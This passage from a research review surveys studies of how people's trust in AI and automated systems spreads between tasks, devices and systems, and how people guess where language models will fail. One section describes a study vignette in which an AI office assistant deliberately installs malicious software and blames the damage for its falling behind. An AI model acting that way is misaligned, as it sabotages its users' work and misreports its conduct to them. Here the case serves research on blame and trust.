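Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian rule required (a slope of 0.52). Other ways of handling incoherent replies gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. The true slope may be higher, because errors in measuring n would lower the estimate. If the estimate is about right, a participant who starts the grammar task expecting 70% accuracy, with an imaginary record of 10 answers (n = 10), and then sees the assistant get 3 out of 10 right will finish at about 60%. The Bayesian rule gives 50%, and the assistant's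 true accuracy is 30%.

Belief also predicted reliance. When belief was 10 points higher, the odds of letting the assistant answer were about a fifth higher, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The link was weakest for the photographs, where participants often used the assistant anyway. Combined with the main result, this means a 10-point difference in belief after one task would change the chance of relying on the assistant at the start of the next by only about one percentage point. Larger differences would matter more, but in this experiment trust transfer affected belief much more than reliance.

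By contrast, among participants with the same belief about the assistant, those 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of using it. The traveller may therefore rely on an assistant more for drug advice than for grammar, even while thinking it equally good at both. Biswas and colleagues call this choice delegation, but it is closer to reliance than to authority, because participants made a new decision for each question.

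### Similar tasks, new rooms and other devices

Grammar, travel and photographs differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show whether people carry over more trust between similar tasks. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, with 32 people, a real household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The robot picked up objects or found its way around a room, and the car parked or handled junctions and lane changes. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks. They then watched it succeed twice or fail twice at related or unrelated tasks, and rated their trust again.

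Trust carried over more between similar tasks. After participants watched the household robot do one task, their trust in it to do another task of the same kind differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it to do the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. Watching the robot also changed trust more for tasks of the same kind, and the pattern was the same for the car. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot correlated at .93 to .94 with trust in it to do tasks that matched the demonstration in kind and difficulty, but only at .5 to .6 for tasks of a different kind.

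After people saw a machine succeed at one task, their trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. With the car, final trust in an easier task differed by 1.25 points from trust in the observed task, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. This pattern is sensible if the same tasks are hard for people and machines, but that assumption often fails for language models.

Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed for tasks of a different kind, though by less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Someone whose rating of the same task moves from 4 to 5, or from 5 to 4, for no particular reason counts as having changed by 1 point. Random variation alone would therefore produce an average above zero, and the study had no comparison group that rated the tasks twice without a demonstration. The finding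 that trust changed more for similar tasks doesn't have this problem, since random variation should affect both kinds of task about equally.

In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) changed the setting as well as the task. In virtual reality, 26 people worked with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a spaceship. They then met the same robot in a warehouse and rated it on ten new jobs, such as stacking boxes and greeting delivery people. Another 25 people saw it only in the warehouse. Median trust across the ten jobs was 3.40 out of 5 for those who had worked with the robot and 3.30 for those who had not, and the two groups gave it similar numbers of jobs to do.

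Fixing broken equipment was an exception. People who had watched the robot mend tubes trusted it more with this job, with a median of 3.5 against 2. The robot's welding tool came out of its body only when in use, so people who had not been on the spaceship had probably never seen it. This transfer of trust looks warranted because those people lacked a relevant fact about the robot.

Another 29 people worked with a robot that made mistakes in training. It misheard an order and failed to recognize a damaged tube, and its welder jammed. In the warehouse, this group's median trust in the robot was 3.35, almost the same as in the other groups. They too trusted the robot with broken equipment more than did people who had never seen it weld. But the robot recovered from each error and then worked normally, so they had also seen it succeed.

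Law and colleagues then showed 52 people online videos of the robot doing one warehouse job and asked how much they would trust it with a different one. Overall, people did not trust the robot more when the two jobs seemed similar. Trust rose with similarity for 12 participants, fell for 23, and showed no relation for 17. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on the individual and not on the tasks. Four pairs of jobs per person are weak evidence for this, because with so few points some people's trust will appear to rise with similarity and others' to fall by chance. The groups in the earlier experiments were also too small to rule out a modest effect. The results do count against a large, general rise in trust after a few minutes of good work on another task.

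A much larger experiment found that trust transferred even between different machines. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people in Japan an animation of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after watching, each participant rated either a self-driving truck or a delivery drone. Their general trust in that device and their expectation that it would succeed both rose, by about the same amount for the drone as for the truck.

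This seems to conflict with the robot experiment, in which similarity mattered a good deal. Some participants said they saw parking and flying as two forms of automatic driving, so the drone may not have seemed very different. Everyone also watched the car succeed before giving a second rating. With no comparison group that skipped the car, part of the rise could come from answering the same questions again or growing used to the animations.

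General trust rose more when one cartoon character floated above the car and then moved to the second device than when each device had its own character, with a different name and voice. Expectations of success did not differ reliably between the two groups. A chat assistant resembles the character that moved, since it keeps its name and manner whatever the subject.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* why a humanlike presentation might matter. Many human skills rest on general abilities, so people who see a system as a thinking being may assume that its skills do too. A doctor who thinks of a program as a pattern detector might trust it only to find pneumonia on a chest scan, while one who thinks it understands scans might also trust it with rarer diseases. Lack and colleagues call the inference from narrow success to broad competence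 a fallacy of composition, though some inferences of this kind are warranted. Their paper is conceptual and does not include an experiment.

### Confident mistakes in trivia and mathematics

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with bets instead of ratings. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI system had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers and had to rely on the confidence figure the system gave with each one. After every bet, they learned whether the system's answer was right.

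In the basic version, the system's confidence figures were informative for ten questions. The system then gave five wrong answers with high confidence before returning to normal. Bets afterwards averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents among people who never saw the confident mistakes, and stayed lower for the rest of the session.

The researchers tested transfer by mixing trivia with mathematics and making the system confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets on that type of question fell by 0.94 cents, while bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, a little over half as much. Participants distinguished between the subjects, but mistakes in one still made them more cautious about the other.

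Some of this caution was reasonable. The same system produced the confidence figures for both subjects, and participants had just learned that those figures could be badly wrong. They may have lost trust in the figures rather than in the system's knowledge. The result also does not show that failure spreads further than success, because the experiment did not include a comparable run of unexpected successes in one subject.

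### Real language models

All these machines followed scripts or performed prepared demonstrations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used real language models. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants now followed the model.

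When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and a model's record made no reliable difference. Reliance also started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing as the model succeeded.

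These experiments show that a model's record affects reliance only if people can see it, but they didn't test transfer, because every conversation involved the same sort of puzzle. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every question in all three tasks, so participants could correct a belief carried over from an earlier task, even if slowly. The traveller can see that the essay has improved but gets no such feedback on the malaria tablets, so a belief carried over from the essay could persist until something goes visibly wrong. However, if people already rely heavily on language models from the first question, success with an essay may not raise their reliance much further.

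*Assistant or Actor?* studied 20 computer science students who used a real AI agent, OpenClaw, to find a file, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submitting it. They trusted it least with the email, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5, and this was also the action they most wanted to approve beforehand, at 4.65. The researchers concluded that people set their trust separately for each task.

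But the tasks differed in how private, important and reversible they were, not in how accurate the agent was. The students may therefore have been cautious about giving the agent authority to send the email, rather than doubtful of its skill. They could limit that authority and still come to believe the agent was skilled at other tasks.

Trust can also carry over between tasks when its average level differs. Everyone might trust an assistant less with email than with files, while those who trust it most with files also trust it most with email. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that university students trusted ChatGPT more to summarize than to find sources, and that those who trusted it more on demanding or factual tasks tended to trust it more overall. General optimism could produce that correlation without any transfer, as it could the main result from the three tasks.

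### Showing reliability task by task

Biswas and colleagues suggest that assistants should show how reliable they are at the task in hand. An assistant might display its accuracy in each domain, or a running count such as eight out of ten factual answers verified in the current session. They also suggest using visibly different layouts for different kinds of task. They did not test any of these ideas.

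The accuracy figure in a display of this kind needs to be validated. A running count is feasible for computer code, where a program either works or fails, but nobody can verify advice on malaria tablets while the traveller is reading it. For the malaria advice, the figure would have to come from earlier tests on similar questions, and someone would have to decide which questions count as similar. For example, a system's accuracy on common travel drugs may not predict well its accuracy on their interactions with a blood-pressure drug.

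People might also give the figures too little weight. Participants in the three tasks saw the right answer every time and still seemed to learn at about half the proper rate. A summary of several hundred tests might influence them more than ten separate results did. An experiment could check this by adding the display to the same three tasks. If the display works, participants should start the grammar task close to 30% whichever task they have just finished.

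In the bets on trivia and mathematics, misleading confidence figures in one subject made people more cautious in the other, so one badly wrong display could lead users to distrust accurate displays elsewhere. Judging by the results with cartoon characters, giving each kind of task its own named assistant might limit this. But it could also stop users from generalizing when skill at one task does predict skill at another.

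## How people guess where a language model will succeed

Most users of a language model see a few answers, form a view of what it can do, and use that view to decide what to ask next. If they decide badly, a capable model can be less useful to them than a weaker one whose limits they understand.

### Performance when people choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to guess where a model will succeed the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that f will answer another question x correctly. Before seeing that answer, the person's belief is b(x | f), and the difference between the two beliefs is what the person inferred about x from the answer to x′.

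These beliefs matter because they affect which questions the model gets. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. When people choose the questions, performance is instead

the sum, over all questions x, of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Because h depends on the model, people may give two models quite different questions.

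Vafa and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both models, a user correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do all three kinds of math.

| | Model A | Model B |
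|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on all 300 questions | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Questions the user gives the model | 100 | 300 |
| Share of those it answers correctly | 100% | 67% |

For model B, the formula gives ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔. B is at least as good as A on every question, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. The user also gets twice as many right answers from B as from A, so B is worse overall only if the harm from a wrong answer is greater than the benefit of a right one.

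Vafa and colleagues prove that a better model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give them, whenever the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. In the extreme case, people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. The proof doesn't establish how often people choose this badly, which depends on what they infer about each model.

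### What people infer from one answer

Researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and revised their estimate.

In a pilot, most random pairs of questions changed nobody's belief. Learning that a model knew a fact about a television comedy, for example, gave people no reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change beliefs, and used those for most of the survey, so the 18,972 judgments they collected contain far more generalizing than a random sample would.

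The judgments were predictable enough that BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could tell a pair of questions that changed beliefs from one that didn't 81% of the time. A simpler rule that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted more changes of belief after a wrong answer (46% of random pairs) than after a right one (32%). Gräf and Unkelbach's work on personality traits suggests the opposite, that successes would spread further than failures. One reason may be that people expect a language model to be right, so they learn more from a mistake.

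The researchers then compared these beliefs with the performance of eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer, and scored each model by how well its results matched those expectations. The score can give extra weight to wrong answers. For example, if someone relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones. The table shows scores for three of the models, where higher is better.

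| Model | Relies when 50% sure | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

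The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, so people would have given its wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions, so a gap this small may be noise.

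The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes each model makes, because the researchers divide it by the highest score that model could have got. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a weak one gets 60 wrong, and people accept 62% and 61% of those wrong answers. They will accept about 12 mistakes from the strong model and 37 from the weak one. The reversal therefore suggests that people were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes, but it doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 would have done more harm.

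Some of this false confidence arises almost automatically, because a more accurate model is more likely to get the first question right. That makes people trust its next answer more, even when that answer is wrong. In the survey, people who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a sum of single-digit numbers, which it got wrong. Llama-2 also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong.

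People may be better at this kind of inference when judging other people. In a smaller test on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues told participants that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. Participants' confidence matched later performance more closely when the answers came from people, perhaps because they applied what they knew about human ability to both.

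### Reading ability from hard tasks

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge a performer within a subject by a single level of ability and rank tasks by a single level of difficulty. People would then see success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

Suppose a strong mathematician solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak one solves 90% and 20%. Someone who initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak should update as follows after seeing one attempt.

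| What the stranger does | Chance that the stranger is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |
| Solves an easy problem | 52% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Fails an easy problem | 17% |

This is sensible if the person knows which problems are hard for the performer. People know roughly what other people find hard, but not what an AI system finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that they fill the gap with human difficulty:

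perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Human projection is the tendency to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a machine. The parameter λ measures the strength of this tendency. At λ = 0, a person judges the machine without reference to what people find hard, and at λ = 1, they assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for both.

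Researchers measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the percentage of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about equally well on those that people found easy and those they found hard, so difficulty for people did not predict its performance.

Participants nevertheless used it as one. One group of 222 people estimated the chance that a random person had solved each problem, and another group of 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. They then saw how the person or ChatGPT did on a different problem and revised their estimate for one of the hardest problems. The table shows the effect of a 10-point increase in human difficulty.

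| Effect of 10 points more human difficulty | Judging a person | Judging ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of success on the problem | 6.6 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Rise in belief after a success on it | 2.1 points larger | 1.6 points larger |
| Fall in belief after a failure on it | 1.6 points smaller | 0.8 points smaller |

Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overestimating it on the easy ones and underestimating it on the hard ones. Difficulty affected their expectations of ChatGPT about half as much as their expectations of people. They may still have fully projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, because they also thought it was better at mathematics in general, and a strong performer's success rate falls less as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the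 effect of difficulty on expectations of people was 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that similarity between problems could explain why a success on a hard problem raised expectations more than a success on an easy one. Participants were revising their estimate for a hard problem, which is more like another hard problem than an easy one. But similarity can't explain why a failure on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty had a smaller effect after failures than after successes, but the effect after failures is better evidence of projection.

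### All-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux then worked out what would happen if someone who projects completely kept using an AI system and watching its results. In their model, a firm can give the system its easy tasks, its hard tasks, both or neither, and people do the rest. The firm already knows how able people are, but learns about the system only from the tasks it hands over. A division of tasks is stable if it is the firm's best choice given its belief about the system's ability, and that belief best fits the results the firm then sees.

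Suppose people solve 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the system solves 66% of both. It is best to use the system for hard tasks only, but a firm that projects from one kind of task to the other won't keep to this. It sees the system outperform people by 43 points on hard tasks, concludes that the system is more able, and expects it to do better on easy tasks too. A firm that starts with easy tasks sees the system do 12 points worse than people and stops using it altogether. Partial adoption is therefore never stable. Rejecting the system is always stable, because the firm then sees no results that might improve its opinion. Full adoption is stable if the system's combined results on both kinds of task suggest that it is more able than people.

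In the model, a firm that has fully adopted the system can't conclude from comparing 66% with 78% that people are better at the easy tasks, because the firm sums up the system in a single level of ability. Real users can track different kinds of task separately, so the theorem describes an extreme. It still identifies a way that success in one area can lead users to give a system more work in others, even when nobody has been dazzled by it.

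The researchers tested a weaker prediction, that people who project less will be less likely to use AI for everything. Participants decided 60 times whether a random person or an AI system should attempt a mathematics problem, and after each decision they saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, with the success rates given above. Participants then chose who should attempt 10 more easy problems and 10 more hard ones.

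One group used an AI named Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. The other group used an AI with no human features, which the experimenters called a "black box". The expected scores in the table follow from the success rates.

| Final choice | Expected score out of 20 | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
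| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI for nothing, or for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

With the black box, fewer people used the AI for everything (p = .016) and more made the best choice (p = .046). Over-adoption did little harm in this case. Someone who used the AI for everything lost only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 4.3 for someone who rejected it. Over-adoption would do more harm if mistakes on the easy tasks did serious damage.

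These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In the first round, with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second round they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The finding that the black box made people less likely to use the AI for everything is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence that it improved their decisions comes from 117 people who also had better labels.

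The black box also lowered people's opinion of the AI before they had seen any results. Adjusting for those opinions left the gap in full adoption at about 20 percentage points. By the end, people's beliefs about the black box's success on easy problems were uncorrelated with their beliefs about its success on hard ones, while people who thought Morgan was good at one kind still tended to think it was good at the other. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the black box had higher functional specificity.

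Other experiments give less reason to think that removing human features would help much. In an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a more humanlike chatbot seemed more human but no better at the things that matter for factual accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), giving a panel of AI advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions, though only about 30 people did each task with the humanlike panel. Neither experiment tested whether people carried beliefs from hard tasks to easy ones, so neither directly contradicts the result with Morgan.

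### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also lead people to reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers. When it fails, it usually gives sound advice on something the parent didn't ask about.

The researchers picked pairs of conversations from about 30,000 real ones. In each pair, two parents had asked the same question in different words and both had got useless answers. Other parents rated how likely a reasonable person was to misunderstand the question in the same way. In one pair, the parents asked which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey told one parent where in the car to install a seat and told the other about brands of baby food. It is easier to imagine a person misunderstanding the question in the first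 way.

The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. Half the parents saw more reasonable mistakes, and half saw less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of those parents asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, and 1.3% used the chatbot in the next three weeks. In the other group, 49% asked for the link and 3.3% used the chatbot.

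The use figures compare about 6 people with 15, so they are much less certain than the figures for the link. But all the parents judged the same chatbot, so its real accuracy can't explain the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, and argue that its odd mistakes were poor evidence about the rest. In an interview for Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers consider how much each kind of mistake damages trust, as well as how many mistakes a model makes.

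People also project their own preferences onto AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid participants to predict what an AI system would choose on a person's behalf in problems about risk, patience and sharing. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants' predictions correlated strongly with their own choices.

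### Few inferences across subjects, strong ones within them

In the survey, most answers did not change people's expectations for the next question, while in the mathematics experiments a single answer shifted beliefs in proportion to the problem's difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux reconcile these results by suggesting that people think of each subject as having its own ability, and see some of these abilities as related. Someone who sees mathematics as related to physics but not to literature will expect more in physics after a success in mathematics, but not in literature. Within mathematics, they will treat the problem's difficulty as a sign of the performer's ability.

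One of the survey's examples fits this account. BERT predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would hardly change people's belief about whether a language model could answer a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. Projection implies this difference, because failing an easy question is much stronger evidence about ability than getting it right. But this is one prediction from a model, and no experiment has yet varied subject and difficulty together.

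If the account is right, people who see writing and medicine as separate should trust a model only a little more about malaria tablets after it corrects an essay well. Success at a very hard task may persuade them that both depend on general intelligence, because people usually attribute rare achievements to exceptional ability. The survey can't test this, since each participant saw only one ordinary benchmark answer before revising a belief. A long record of success, or one famous success, could spread trust much further.

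Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Users seldom know how a model works or what it learned from, and human difficulty at least gives them a starting point for guessing where it will fail. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid false inferences, but might learn so slowly that they missed useful help. Whether projection is worth the risk of false inferences depends on how closely a model's mistakes follow human difficulty.

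### Whether newer models fail where people do

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models more recent than the ChatGPT of 2023, whose mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. It compared the models with students on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, using the error rates of the students who sat it. Students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they could reason at length. These figures correspond to correlations of about .5 and .4, so people would have been somewhat justified in expecting these models to struggle with the problems that humans find hard.

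Some models' error rates rose more than others' on problems that students found harder. When weaker models reasoned at length, their error rates rose roughly in step with the students'. For leading models such as GPT-5.1, the error rate rose by less than 4 points when 10% more students got a problem wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had expected a rise of 3.2 points for ChatGPT, which was wrong for that model but would have been reasonable for some of the leading models. It would also be wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 99.4% of the problems, so their difficulty could predict little about its errors.

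A model's overall score does little to help users predict where it will succeed. Park and colleagues found that models with nearly the same score could improve in opposite ways when they reasoned at length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught up with students mostly on the hardest problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so slightly more on the easy ones. Extra reasoning also made some models fail problems they had already solved, which happened on 2% to 5% of the easier problems in the three model families the researchers examined.

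Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models tended to make mistakes on the same questions about everyday causes, but the most accurate models resembled people less. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that people's accuracy on deliberately confusing computer code correlated with that of small reasoning models (.30 to .47), but almost not at all with that of models not trained to reason. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which no human judgment was correct.

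Models don't seem to be much better at guessing what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about how difficult exam questions were, but their estimates didn't match students' results any better.

All these comparisons are between questions of the same kind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of task in *Humanity's First Exam* and found that the relationship reversed. They gave 18 current models 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy correlated at −.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy.

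The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions may exaggerate this reversal. They kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. To make a model fail at logic or arithmetic, they may have had to write trickier questions than they needed for pictures, which would lower people's scores on the tasks that models do best. The result therefore doesn't mean that models do worse on whatever people find easy in everyday use. The best models still answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try.

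The same tests also help show how much a silly mistake should count against a model. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four that differed only in details such as names or layout. A model that lacked the needed skill should have failed most of a group. But for the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any mistakes had them on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. Someone who sees one of these models miscount the mugs in a picture therefore learns little about how it will do on the next picture of mugs, and even less about its logic.

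## How one AI's failure lowers trust in others

An AI system's mistake can change what people expect of that system and of others. Researchers have studied the effect on trust in the system itself for longer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarizes later work showing that people have no clear preference between a human adviser and an algorithm when they don't know how well either performs. After bad advice, they turn away from the algorithm more than from the human, unless the algorithm can learn.

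Longoni and colleagues then tested whether one algorithm's mistake also makes people distrust another algorithm that has made none, an effect they call algorithmic transference. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, and most of the studies were about government benefits.

### From Arkansas to Kentucky

In one of these studies, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the calculation, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm, or a person, employed by Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

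The result was similar in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). In the other studies the gap ranged from about half a point to one point.

None of the studies included a group that read about no failure. People who had never heard of Tammy Dobbs might still expect more mistakes from an unfamiliar algorithm than from an unfamiliar official, so her story might not explain the whole gap. Participants in some of the studies learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but they did not get separate figures for algorithms and people.

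In another study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The message should not have changed a general dislike of algorithms, so at least some of the distrust probably came from the first algorithm's failure. However, the message was blunt, and participants may have guessed from it what answer the researchers expected.

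Longoni and colleagues think distrust spreads because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are, just as they tend to see members of other groups as alike. The 502 participants in one study rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing the same work at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference.

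Under the correlation benchmark, perceived similarity is a belief about how closely one system's reliability tracks another's. If Arkansas and Kentucky ran the same software, a failure in one state would be excellent evidence about the other. Longoni and colleagues consider shared software unlikely, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors. But two agencies can buy the same software and can't employ the same official, so it is probably reasonable to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from an official's, though the studies can't show how much more.

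In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, across four experiments, that people generalized an AI system's errors more widely than a person's. They attribute this instead to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Explaining how systems differ should help if perceived similarity is the cause, but showing that developers have corrected the fault should help more if the cause is perceived inflexibility.

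### Blame for one assistant and for all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied misconduct rather than failures of competence like those in Arkansas. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant followed standard procedure to install software it needed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various bad things, such as breaking the law despite orders not to.

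About 720 people took part in the first experiment, where "others of its kind" meant chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The second had 684 participants. Its assistant was named Ezal, and its questions were about AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage than after the neutral version.

| Who misbehaved | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group |
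|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant (experiment 1) | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| Human assistant (experiment 1) | 2.63 | 0.82 |
| AI named Ezal (experiment 2) | 2.79 | 1.10 |
| Human named Ezal (experiment 2) | 2.88 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the increases for the two groups did not differ reliably. In the second, blame spread to AIs in general but hardly at all to humans in general, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

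That name may be too strong. People have met many other humans, so they learn little about humanity from one saboteur, but few have much experience of how AI systems behave. Someone who weighed the evidence sensibly in both cases could show the same pattern. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to do bad things (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). Unlike the first experiment, the second named the assistant, widened the groups and asked everyone about both, so we can't tell which of these changes stopped blame from spreading among humans.

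### Faulty gauges and falling oxygen masks

Research on machines with several automated parts began earlier. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) explains its two main terms with a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions.

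In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2010), 36 people flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid that reported faults, and participants could agree with it or ignore it. Each aid was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. When one aid was unreliable, participants also trusted the reliable one less.

With two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reviews later experiments that reduced this share. Rice and Geels used four gauges and found the same effect. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight, with one aid that was right only 70% of the time, and distrust still spread to the others. The eight aids were right about 96% of the time on average, so even someone who judged them all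 by that average had little reason to doubt the reliable ones.

These results seem to conflict with the findings from simulated plants that Lee and See described, where operators kept trusting controllers that worked independently of a faulty one. Keller and Rice's participants were busy flying, which could have kept them from tracking each aid separately. But Rice and Geels gave their participants no second task, so workload can't be the whole explanation.

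Geels-Blair and colleagues found that one aid's false alarms lowered trust in other aids more than its missed faults did. The difference is probably larger outside the laboratory, because operators can recognize a false alarm as soon as they check it but may never learn of a fault the aid missed.

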